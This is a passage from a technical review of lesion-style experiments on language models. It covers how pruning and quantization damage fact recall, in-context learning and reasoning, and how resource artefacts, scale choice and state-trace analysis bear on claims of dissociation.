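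Cui and colleagues measured the effect by testing how well the models' internal vectors predicted the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The core lesion reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60%. The language-specific lesions had smaller effects, and in the model they present in detail, each reduced accuracy most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also reduced accuracy more for each other's speakers than for Chinese speakers.

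The language-specific result is the more convincing of the two because its three lesions serve as controls for one another. They are the same size, and the same procedure selected them and spread them across the layers. The core lesion is harder to interpret because it damaged the model so badly that almost any measure computed from it would get worse, including its predictions of brain activity. In one case perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would score about 150,000.

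The random condition does not rule out general collapse as the explanation, because removing an equal number of random weights need not do equal harm, and Cui and colleagues do not explain how they chose the random weights. They acknowledge the problem and propose varying the share of weights removed and comparing lesions that raise perplexity equally. If a small core lesion still worsened the brain predictions more than a larger random lesion with the same perplexity, general collapse could not explain the difference.

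## Single dissociation and the loss of facts before in-context learning

Developers often judge a pruned model by an overall measure such as perplexity. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* whether such measures hide uneven damage. They pruned six models in steps and found that the models lost the ability to recall facts much earlier than the ability to use information in the prompt.

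### How the pruning methods choose weights

The simplest way to prune a model is to remove the weights closest to zero. Jin and colleagues used two methods that also take into account the inputs each weight receives. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) introduced one, and *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other, Wanda.

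Both methods run a small sample of text, the calibration text, through the model and try to keep each layer's outputs close to what they were. If W is a matrix of weights, X is its inputs on the calibration text and Ŵ is the pruned matrix, the aim is to make this quantity small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Wanda uses a shortcut. It gives the weight w_ij, which connects input j to output i, the score

|w_ij| × ‖x_j‖

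where ‖x_j‖ is the overall size of input j on the calibration text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others as they were. A weight of 0.2 on an input of size 10 scores 2, so it outranks a weight of 0.9 on an input of size 1.

SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Suppose two inputs to a neuron are always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.5. SparseGPT can delete the 0.3 and raise the 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the neuron's output. Frantar and Alistarh used it to remove 60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, and perplexity hardly rose.

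Jin and colleagues pruned the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold more than 97.5% of the weights. They did not prune the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors), the steps that rescale vectors, or the final matrix that turns a vector into scores for the next token. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

Pruning of this kind is a diffuse but nonrandom lesion. It removes the weights that matter least for the calibration text, so it gives less protection to abilities that text rarely exercises.

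### Four kinds of task

Jin and colleagues built a series of tasks that depend less and less on stored facts. They could not isolate fact recall or in-context learning completely, because every task requires some knowledge of language and some reading of the prompt.

In a closed-book task, the model gets a question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, along with one unrelated question and answer to show the format. An open-book task adds a passage that contains the answer, although the model may still answer from memory. In the overriding task, the passage supports a made-up answer, and only that answer counts as correct, so a model that recalls the true fact gets the question wrong.

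The last kind of task requires the model to learn a function. The prompt shows 32 lists of four whole numbers, each with a label, and the model has to label a new list. The hidden rule that determines the labels may be a small neural network, a decision tree, or a linear classifier, which divides the possible lists with a flat boundary. Jin and colleagues drew a new rule at random for each of 2,048 prompts, so no fact from training could supply the answer.

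Jin and colleagues averaged their main results over four models, two from OPT (13 and 30 billion weights) and two from LLaMA (13 and 33 billion). For each task, they reported the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the intact models' accuracy. The 5% is relative, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%.

| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity within a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
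| TriviaQA, closed-book | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Passage or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Passage or weights | 60% |
| DisentQA, overriding | Passage | 70% |
| Linear classifier | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

Perplexity was a poor indicator of the loss of facts. At 40% sparsity, pruning had already impaired the smaller LLaMA's ability to answer TriviaQA questions without a passage, but the model's perplexity had risen only from 6.6 to 7.1.

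The two versions of TriviaQA allow the most direct comparison because they use the same kind of question. But the open-book version has only the 881 questions whose passages fit into the models' input, while the closed-book version has 7,993.

The overriding result is harder to interpret. Pruning could improve the score by weakening the model's memory of the true answer, which competes with the made-up one. This may be why one pruned version of the larger OPT model did 9.7% better on this task than the intact model. The score also depends on whether a model tends to follow its memory or the context, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the phrasing of a question can substantially change how much a model relies on memorised knowledge. The function-learning tasks avoid these problems because the model has no memorised answer to follow.

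Jin and colleagues checked whether the function-learning tasks survived only because they were easy. When they lengthened the lists from four numbers to eight, the models tolerated even more pruning, up to 80%. With 16 numbers, even the intact models were close to guessing. The 80% figure may partly reflect how they measured the loss. A model that scores 60% on a choice between two labels can fall to 57% and stay within the limit, though it has lost 30% of its advantage over guessing. The check also does not rule out that both abilities draw on one resource and that fact recall needs more of it.

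The abilities were lost in the same order when Jin and colleagues changed the pruning method and the models. With Wanda, the pruning limits were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for open-book TriviaQA and 50% for the linear classifier. With SparseGPT on two versions of Pythia, a model with 12 billion weights, the limits for the same tasks were 20%, 30% and 50%.

### Smaller models that were never pruned

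Jin and colleagues also compared intact OPT models of different sizes, each trained separately on the same amount of text. Moving from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. On the open-book questions, a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy. Function learning was similarly insensitive to size.

The pattern is therefore not just a side effect of how SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights. But the 13-billion-parameter model is 57% smaller than the 30-billion-parameter one, with no model between them, so the comparison is too coarse to confirm that fact recall begins to decline after a reduction of about 30%. A small model is also not a damaged version of a large one, so the comparison can show how many weights an ability needs, but not whether two abilities use different weights within the same model.

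### The storage explanation

Jin and colleagues suggest that recalling facts takes more weights than learning from examples in the prompt. Knowing the capital of Australia doesn't help a model name the capital of Peru, so each independent fact should need some storage of its own. Learning from examples may need only one procedure that works on any set of examples, and a fairly small set of weights might carry it out. They mention gradient descent as a candidate, which is the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train models.

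They offer this as a conjecture, and their results are weak evidence that the procedure needs few weights. If a model still learns a classifier after losing 60% of its weights, the remaining 40% are enough, but in the largest LLaMA model that 40% is about 13 billion weights.

A direct test would use models trained on invented facts, so that the researcher knows how many facts each model has learned. If facts need storage, models of the same size that have learned more facts should begin to forget at a lower sparsity, while their ability to learn from examples should be unaffected. A researcher could test the other half of the conjecture by searching for the smallest set of weights that still supports the function-learning tasks.

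Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a pattern that fits the storage explanation. They measured curvature in OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights. Curvature is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a given direction. On average, it is higher for directions that matter for many kinds of text than for those that matter for only a few passages.

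Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from feed-forward matrices in three late layers. The model kept 74–86% of its accuracy on closed-book questions, 93–99% on open-book questions and 95–106% on logical reasoning. It could complete only 3–16% of the passages it had previously recited word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) similarly reports that pruning redundant attention heads reduced verbatim recitation.

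Removing low-curvature directions reduced recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. Removing narrowly used directions should have this effect if rare facts depend on weights that little else uses.

The model kept only 66–74% of its accuracy on arithmetic-heavy tests. On one word problem, it wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This loss is harder to fit into the storage explanation, because addition looks like a general procedure and not a list of facts. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations: the model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need specialised directions that little else uses.

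### Lost facts or failed retrieval

Fact recall could also fail because a pruned model still holds the facts but can no longer retrieve them. In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether compressed models had lost the facts or only the ability to retrieve them. They compared trained vectors placed before the prompt, which might redirect the model to knowledge it still had, with small sets of additional weights, which might teach it the knowledge again. The vectors worked as well as the weights or better, so they concluded that compression had mostly displaced the knowledge. But after pruning, even the best methods raised average accuracy by only 0.37%, so these results give little indication of what happened to the facts the models still could not recall.

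Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a more informative comparison in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They used Wanda to remove half of the eight billion weights in Qwen3-8B and tested the model on questions in nine languages. They selected the questions that the intact model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from four options. On 28% of these, the pruned model still chose the right option but could no longer give the answer in its own words.

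In those cases the correct first token had typically dropped from first to third or fourth among the model's candidates. When Wen and colleagues gave the model ten random attempts at each question, it answered correctly at least once on 56.3% of questions after pruning, compared with 57.0% before.

These prompts included a passage containing the answer, so the experiment shows that pruning can impair the use of a passage, but not whether it erases stored facts. When the model answered in its own words, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Without the passages, the same method could test the storage explanation. Over repeated attempts or when choosing among options, the model should then produce facts it had only failed to retrieve, but not facts it had lost.

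### Knowledge and reasoning in newer models

Later pruning studies have more often compared knowledge with reasoning than with learning from examples. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained further on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They pruned it with SparseGPT and gave it four tests:

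- MuSiQue, without passages, asks questions that require the model to recall and combine several facts.
- AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for school students.
- FOLIO asks what follows logically from statements in the prompt.
- Temporal Sequences asks when someone could have done something, given a schedule in the prompt.

| Sparsity | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
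| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

The MuSiQue scores include partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. At 40% sparsity, the model had lost 37% of its MuSiQue score and about 10% or less of each other score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning.

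That conclusion holds for FOLIO and Temporal Sequences, which supply the necessary information in the prompt, but not for mathematics. At 50% sparsity, the model lost 58% of its AIME score and 42% of its MuSiQue score. The figures in the table come from single runs, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop at 40% sparsity amounts to two problems. MuSiQue also tests more than fact recall, because a model can recall every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. The other pruned model, a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights, answered only 1% of the MuSiQue questions exactly right before pruning, so its score could hardly fall.

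von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reached the opposite conclusion. After they removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its scores on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

Part of this gap arises because the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. The model kept about two thirds of its score, but only 43% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer, it kept 25% of its score. Correcting for guessing therefore narrows the gap from 41 percentage points to 18. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the corrected figures were nearly equal, at 90% for MMLU and 87% for GSM8K, although the model kept only 56% of its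 score on a harder mathematics test.

Multiple-choice questions also show the model the correct answer among the options. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, pruning did about four times as much harm, adjusted for starting scores, when the model had to produce the answer as when it had to choose one. Von Rad and colleagues' knowledge tests may therefore miss losses that closed-book questions would reveal.

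The order in which abilities fail also depends partly on the calibration text the researcher chooses, not only on how the model works. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems instead of ordinary web text, GSM8K accuracy after pruning rose from 36.9% to 55% without a large drop in knowledge scores.

The choice of pruning method may have a similar effect. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Wanda with a method that protects the attention heads most important for reasoning problems. At 20% sparsity, Llama-3-8B scored much higher on science questions with this method than with Wanda (70.8% against 43.9%) but lower on GSM8K (65.4% against 72.1%). These scores look noisy, however, because the model pruned with Wanda scored only 59.5% on GSM8K at 10% sparsity.

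The newer studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mathematical ability is fragile in all three main studies, and mathematics makes up most of von Rad and colleagues' reasoning score. Zhang and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues both found that reasoning from information in the prompt is more robust than closed-book recall. Jin and colleagues' distinction between stored facts and information in the prompt therefore seems to hold in newer models, at least in English, but a broader claim that pruning spares reasoning does not. The evidence on learning new functions from examples still comes mainly from models released in 2022 and 2023.

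### Whether any lesion does the reverse

The loss of facts before in-context learning is a single dissociation. Repeating the finding with more models or pruning methods makes it more reliable but does not turn it into a double dissociation, which would also require a lesion that destroys in-context learning and spares facts.

Jin and colleagues came closest to looking for a lesion that impairs in-context learning but spares facts. They pruned only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers of the smaller LLaMA model. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered closed-book TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The two lesions impaired the model's ability to learn a linear classifier in context about equally. Pruning attention therefore spared facts more than pruning the feed-forward layers did, but it did not selectively impair in-context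 learning.

The comparison is also uneven, because this model has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so removing 60% of each removes about twice as many feed-forward weights. This could explain the greater loss of facts, but not why the larger lesion did no more harm to learning from examples.

A lesion that removed in-context learning but spared fact recall would have to be quite specific. A model must process a question before it can recall the answer, so a lesion that stopped it from using the prompt at all would also destroy fact recall. Selected attention heads are the most likely targets, because attention carries information from the examples to the new question.

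Pruning might also produce the reverse pattern if researchers changed the calibration text. Jin and colleagues' methods preserve whatever the calibration text exercises, and von Rad and colleagues showed that a different text can protect a different ability. A researcher could test this by calibrating on closed-book questions, pruning until accuracy begins to fall, and checking whether learning from examples fails before fact recall.

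## Task difficulty, ceiling effects and resource artefacts

Pruning may impair fact recall before in-context learning simply because fact recall is harder. Suppose both abilities depend on the same resource, such as the amount of information the weights can hold, and fact recall needs more of it. Pruning would then impair fact recall first, even if the model had no separate mechanism for recalling facts. Neuropsychologists call this kind of apparent dissociation a resource artefact.

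### How one resource can imitate two abilities

Let r be the share of the resource that a lesion leaves, from 1 in the intact model down to 0. Suppose that accuracy depends on r through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

accuracy on task A = σ(10(r − 0.3))

accuracy on task B = σ(10(r − 0.6))

The two curves have the same shape, but task B needs more of the resource. Accuracy reaches 50% at r = 0.3 on task A and at r = 0.6 on task B.

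| Resource left (r) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.6 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.4 | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 26.9% | 1.8% |

Task B is harder than task A even for the intact model, but a ceiling effect hides the difference. The intact model scores above 98% on both tasks, and scores so close to 100% leave little room for tasks to differ. On a test of 200 questions, it would make about four errors on task B and probably none on task A. At r = 0.5, the model scores 88% on task A and 27% on task B, so the existing difference in difficulty looks like a striking single dissociation.

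Real pruning curves often have a plateau like this. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), the larger of the ten models tested, such as OPT-30B, kept nearly the same scores on reasoning tasks until they had lost 50–60% of their weights, after which their scores declined. On such a plateau, the score is a poor measure of how much of a resource the model has lost.

One resource can even imitate a double dissociation if the tasks differ in how sharply they respond to its loss:

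accuracy on task C = σ(20(r − 0.5))

accuracy on task D = σ(4(r − 0.5))

| Resource left (r) | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 31% |

The mild lesion lowers performance by 2 percentage points on task C and 19 on task D. The severe lesion lowers it by 98 points on task C and 57 on task D. The mild lesion harms D more and the severe lesion harms C more, although they differ only in severity. This could not happen under the earlier formula with a general ability g, where losses from damage to g always kept the same ratio. Here the ratio changes because the curves bend.

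Bullinaria, following Shallice, explains how to recognise this artefact by comparing the variants on each task. The mildly damaged variant does better than the severely damaged one on both tasks, so it may have more of the resource left. If each variant did better than the other on one task, a single resource that helps both tasks could not explain the result.

### Whether closed-book questions are just harder

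Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, treat difficulty as the main reason why some tasks fail before others. They removed the smallest weights from several models and made the same tasks easier or harder. For the language model Vicuna-7B, they varied the number of answer options in MMLU, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the length of the passage given with each TriviaQA question. Pruning lowered scores more on the harder versions. With five worked examples, the model could lose up to 14% of its weights without lowering its MMLU score, but with no examples it could not.

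Yin and colleagues put closed-book questions at the hard end of the same difficulty scale as questions with passages, whereas Jin and colleagues think the two kinds of question test different abilities. The passage-length comparison best supports Yin and colleagues' view, because every version requires the model to find an answer in a text. Removing the passage makes the question harder but also changes what the model has to do, so the closed-book result fits both views.

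The comparison of answer options has a different problem. Yin and colleagues measure loss as a share of the intact model's score:

(pruned score − intact score) / intact score

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and picks answers to the rest at random, and pruning cuts that 60% to 30%. Every row below assumes this same loss, but the relative drop in accuracy differs between rows.

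| Format | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80% | 65% | 19% |
| Three options | 73.3% | 53.3% | 27% |
| Four options | 70% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Written answer | 60% | 30% | 50% |

Adding options lowers the chance floor, the score that guessing alone would earn, and this makes the relative loss larger. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty would therefore appear even if every format were equally fragile. To correct a score s for a chance floor c, a researcher can use

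(s − c) / (1 − c)

which gives 60% before pruning and 30% after it in every row. The correction assumes that the model guesses at random when it doesn't know, so it overstates knowledge if the model can rule out some wrong options.

Chance floors don't explain all the evidence that difficulty matters. Yin and colleagues also ranked three tests by how far Vicuna-13B scored below people. The hardest by this measure, OpenBookQA, has four options, and the intact model scored 36.4%, so it could lose only 31% of its score before reaching chance. The easiest, PIQA, has two options, and the model could lose 36% of its original 78.35%. The floor therefore biased the comparison slightly against the finding that harder tests suffer more.

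### The choice of scale

Even when guessing doesn't affect the scores, researchers can disagree about which of two tasks a lesion harmed more, for example if accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on one task and from 50% to 40% on the other.

| Measure of loss | 90% to 80% | 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the original score | 11% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.41 |

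Both tasks lose the same number of percentage points, but the second loses a larger share of its score and the first loses more in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. This scale stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling.

For tasks A and B, the log-odds are 10(r − 0.3) and 10(r − 0.6). Both fall by 5 when r falls from 1 to 0.5, so the dissociation disappears. For tasks C and D, the log-odds always fall in a ratio of five to one, so the double dissociation becomes a single dissociation. The results are this simple only because the examples use logistic curves. If accuracy depends on the resource in another way, converting to log-odds could create a dissociation instead of removing one.

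Log-odds are also unreliable near the ceiling, so changing the scale can't fix a very easy test. On a test of 200 questions, going from one error to two lowers the log-odds by 0.70, whereas one extra error at 50% accuracy lowers them by 0.02.

### Matching questions by difficulty

Instead of adjusting the scores, a researcher could choose fact questions and function-learning prompts that are equally hard, then prune the model and see whether it still fails on the facts first. Jin and colleagues and most later pruning studies compared whole tests, so they did not use this method to rule out a difference in difficulty.

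Matching tasks on accuracy in the intact model is not enough, because tasks A and B both start above 98% and then separate as damage increases. Matching accuracy at one level of damage is not enough either, because tasks C and D both score 50% at r = 0.5 but differ at lower and higher values of r.

A better method would be to add increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of copies of the model, and to select questions from each task so that accuracy falls at the same rate on both. The researcher would then prune a fresh copy. If both sets of questions depend on a single resource, their scores should still match after pruning, because they matched at every level of that resource. If pruning harmed factual recall first, the two tasks would have to differ in some other way.

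Some questions would enter the matched sets by luck, so the researcher should check the match with new samples of noise. Matching could also make the fact questions unrepresentative. If fact recall is generally more fragile, the fact questions that withstand as much noise as the function-learning prompts may mostly concern famous people and places.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that does not require choosing a scale. It uses a state-trace plot, which graphs one task's score against another's, with one point for each damaged variant. Neither axis shows the amount of damage.

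Suppose that both scores depend on one process, p:

t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p)

Suppose also that g₁ and g₂ are monotonic, meaning that each always moves in one direction as p increases. Every variant then lies on a single curve that either always rises or always falls. Converting accuracy to log-odds would change the curve's shape but not the order of the variants' scores on a task.

Three variants are enough to break this rule.

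| Variant | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.5 |

X scores higher than Y on both tasks, while Z scores higher than Y on task 1 but lower on task 2. Dunn and Kirsner call this combination a reversed association. If task 1 scores are plotted against task 2 scores, no monotonic curve can pass through all three points.

Y and Z alone could lie on a falling curve if the process helped task 1 and hurt task 2. X rules out that possibility. If a researcher assumes that more of the process never hurts either task, Y and Z are enough to rule out a single-process explanation without X.

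A reversed association reveals less about the two processes than Dunn and Kirsner thought. They had argued that it occurs only when the processes are functionally independent, which means that the level of one does not fix the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, give a counter-example. Let the score on task 1 be p + q, so that both processes help, and let q = −p². The score is then

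t₁ = p − p²

which rises from 0.16 at p = 0.2 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0.16 at p = 0.8. If the score on task 2 is simply p, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions. This is a reversed association, yet p fixes q completely.

Kadlec and van Rooij conclude that, if both scores are monotonic, a reversed association shows that at least two processes exist. It doesn't show that the processes are independent or that either task uses a process the other doesn't. To infer independence, a researcher must also assume either that the processes never move in opposite directions when one depends on the other, or that each task uses only one process and any dependence between the processes is monotonic. In a language model, the first assumption would fail if two mechanisms competed, so that weakening one strengthened the other.

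### What one curve or two can mean

A single curve does not prove that there is only one process. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) explain in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* that several processes can produce one curve if the experiment changes them in step, or if both tasks combine them in the same way. They suggest trying other manipulations, since getting the same curve from all of them would be an increasingly unlikely coincidence.

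They also argue that an ordinary dissociation, in which a manipulation affects one task and not the other, is not evidence for two processes. A single rising curve could explain the result if the unaffected score had actually fallen very slightly, but not if it had risen very slightly. Finding more such dissociations does not strengthen the evidence if a single curve fits them all.

Newell, Dunn and Kalish applied this reasoning to an experiment in which a memory load impaired people's learning of categories defined by a rule but had little effect on their learning of other categories. One curve fitted the results once they left out participants who had learned nothing. A similar problem could arise in damage studies if a researcher averages results from several copies of a model and some have collapsed completely.

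Two curves on a state-trace plot are weak evidence of separate systems. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, show that the plot can reveal how many quantities vary but not how many systems they belong to. They compare this to the flight of a cannonball, which depends on its initial speed and direction. The plot would look the same whether someone called the flight one process, because Newton's laws explain all of it, or two, because the gunpowder sets the speed and the barrel sets the direction.

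Ashby and Bamber also object to the assumption that scores are monotonic. Paying more attention to one feature of an object can help a person classify it up to a point, but beyond that it does harm because the person neglects another feature. Here a single varying quantity traces a curve that rises and then falls. A language model's tendency to rely on the prompt over its memory might work the same way if some passages contain errors.

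Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, obtained two curves from a network that most psychologists would regard as a single system. They trained small recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as input, on two kinds of sequence. The groups of networks differed only in learning rate, the size of each correction during training. Fast and slow learning rates produced different curves. When the researchers removed the feedback and used only one layer of adjustable weights, both learning rates produced the same curve.

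A transformer is far more complex than either of these networks, so it would be surprising if the effects of all damage to it fell on one curve. Ruling out a single-resource explanation is therefore only a first step towards showing that a model has separate parts.

### Applying the test to facts and in-context learning

Jin and colleagues' main experiment follows one path of increasing sparsity. As long as both abilities decline along that path, plotting one against the other gives a single rising curve, no matter how much earlier fact recall fails. The gap between the two abilities' pruning limits therefore cannot rule out that both depend on one resource. Testing more levels of sparsity would only add points to the same curve.

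A second kind of damage could refute the single-resource explanation by producing a different curve of scores on one task against the other. For example, one lesion might leave a model with 40% accuracy on facts and 80% on function learning, while another leaves it with 50% and 60%, so each variant would score higher than the other on one task. Yeates and colleagues point out that the curves have to cover some of the same range of scores, because otherwise they could be parts of the same curve.

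Jin and colleagues came close to this design when they pruned only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The two lesions differed in their effect on fact recall but not on function learning. A single resource could still explain this result, because the feed-forward lesion was larger and may have left less of the resource. That difference may have affected only fact recall because function learning was still close to its plateau.

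The next step would be to prune more of the attention layers, until fact recall was only slightly better than in the model with pruned feed-forward layers. If function learning was then clearly worse than in that model, a single resource that helps both tasks could not explain the difference.

Comparing pruning methods does not settle the question either. When Wanda replaced SparseGPT, the sparsity limit for closed-book TriviaQA stayed the same but the limit for the linear classifier fell. This does not show that the two abilities follow different curves, because the limits are levels of sparsity rather than scores, and Wanda may do more damage to both abilities at 60% sparsity.

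Sheth and colleagues compared two pruning methods, and each method gave the higher score on one test. This is the right form for a dissociation, but the scores were noisy, and the tests covered science and mathematics rather than facts and in-context learning.

Another possible exception is the task with made-up answers, on which pruning sometimes improved the score. If fact recall got worse at the same sparsity, the two scores moved in opposite directions, which we would not expect from losing a resource that helps both tasks. But memory competes with the passage on this task, and Kadlec and van Rooij's counter-example shows that two competing processes need not be independent.

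### What the similarity to smaller models implies

Even without pruning, performance on facts declines before performance on in-context tasks as models get smaller. In *The Cost of Scaling Down Large Language Models* (2024), the published version of their paper, Jin and colleagues infer that the disparity is a general effect of reducing model size, whether by pruning or by training a smaller model.

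This similarity fits a single resource more easily than two separate abilities. If pruning a large model and training a small one both reduce some general capacity, they should move fact recall and in-context learning along the same curve. Two separate abilities could follow the same curve only if both ways of reducing size affected them in the same proportions.

The published comparison shows only that the abilities decline in the same order, not that they follow the same curve. A researcher could prune OPT-30B until it answered as many closed-book questions correctly as the intact OPT-13B, and compare how well the two models learn functions. Equal scores would favour a common capacity, while a large difference would suggest that pruning and training a smaller model affect different things. Differences between separately trained models could also contribute to such a gap.

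### Sampling error

All these comparisons depend on scores from a limited number of questions. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the 7,993 closed-book TriviaQA questions, 1.1 for the 2,048 function-learning prompts and 1.7 for the 881 open-book questions. Jin and colleagues accept a relative loss of up to 5%, which is 3 points at that accuracy. Chance could therefore shift the highest acceptable sparsity for open-book questions by one level, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% sparsity for facts and 60% for function learning.

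Testing every variant on the same questions reduces the standard error of the difference between them, because only questions whose outcome changes affect that difference. If a model is tested on the 881 open-book questions before and after pruning, and it then fails 60 it used to get right and answers 30 it used to get wrong, the net loss is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. If the two versions were tested on separate sets of 881 questions, the standard error would be about 2.3.

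A search for reversed associations can produce false positives. If two model variants have the same true accuracy on both tasks, chance will make each appear better on a different task about half the time. A hundred variants form 4,950 pairs, so some of these chance reversals will look convincing. Researchers should use half of the questions to find promising pairs and the other half to test them.

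In Yin and colleagues' experiments, scores fell steadily as pruning increased, and they fell more on harder versions of a task. Quantization produced no such regular pattern, which counts against the idea that both kinds of damage simply deplete the same resource. However, some quantized models did slightly better than the intact one, and with changes that small, noise could hide a pattern that more severe quantization would reveal.

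## Whether quantization harms knowledge first

Pruned models tend to lose stored facts before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt. If quantized models also lost facts first, facts would seem fragile under any general damage; otherwise, the order would depend partly on the kind of lesion.

### How rounding damages a model

Most models store each weight in 16 bits. A weight stored in b bits can take only 2^b values, which is 16 at four bits and four at two bits. The distance between neighbouring values is called the step. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.4.

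Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual formula for the step:

s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

Each group of 128 weights has its own step, which is the gap between adjacent values that a quantized weight can take. If the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.8 and the values are evenly spaced across that range, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits, about 0.21 at 3 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits.

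| Bits | Step | 0.37 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One outlier can make rounding less accurate for a whole group of weights. If the largest weight is 3.8 instead of 0.8, the four-bit step size becomes 0.3, so 0.37 rounds to 0.3 and 0.12 rounds to 0. Smaller groups limit this error to fewer weights, but the model then has to store more step sizes.

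Pruning deletes some weights and can leave the rest unchanged. Quantizing a whole model is a diffuse lesion because rounding changes nearly every weight slightly and deletes only those that round to zero.

Two common methods limit the damage from rounding. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded, much as SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights after deleting one. If GPTQ rounds 0.37 to 0.4 and a later weight always receives the same input, it can lower the later weight by 0.03 to compensate. AWQ protects weights that receive unusually large inputs, because a rounding error of 0.03 changes the output by 0.3 when the input is 10. It enlarges these weights before rounding them and shrinks their inputs to match. For example, doubling 0.37 gives 0.74, which rounds to 0.7. With the input halved, this acts like a weight of 0.35, so the error is 0.02 instead of 0.03.

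Quantization can also be limited to one part of a model. Zhang and colleagues rounded single matrices of an eight-billion-weight Llama reasoning model to three bits. Rounding only the "up" matrix in the last layer, 0.7% of all weights, cut average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.2% to 48.9%. That copy scored 20.0% on AIME and 63.6% on Temporal Sequences. A copy with only the first layer's "up" matrix rounded scored 6.7% on AIME and 80.4% on Temporal Sequences, so each copy did better than the other on one test. But the AIME difference is only four problems out of 30 and could be chance.

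### Why equal rounding can do unequal harm

Rounding all the weights in the same way can still harm some tasks more than others. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, treated a weight matrix's original output as a signal and the change caused by rounding as noise. They split the ratio of signal to noise, in decibels, into three parts:

signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

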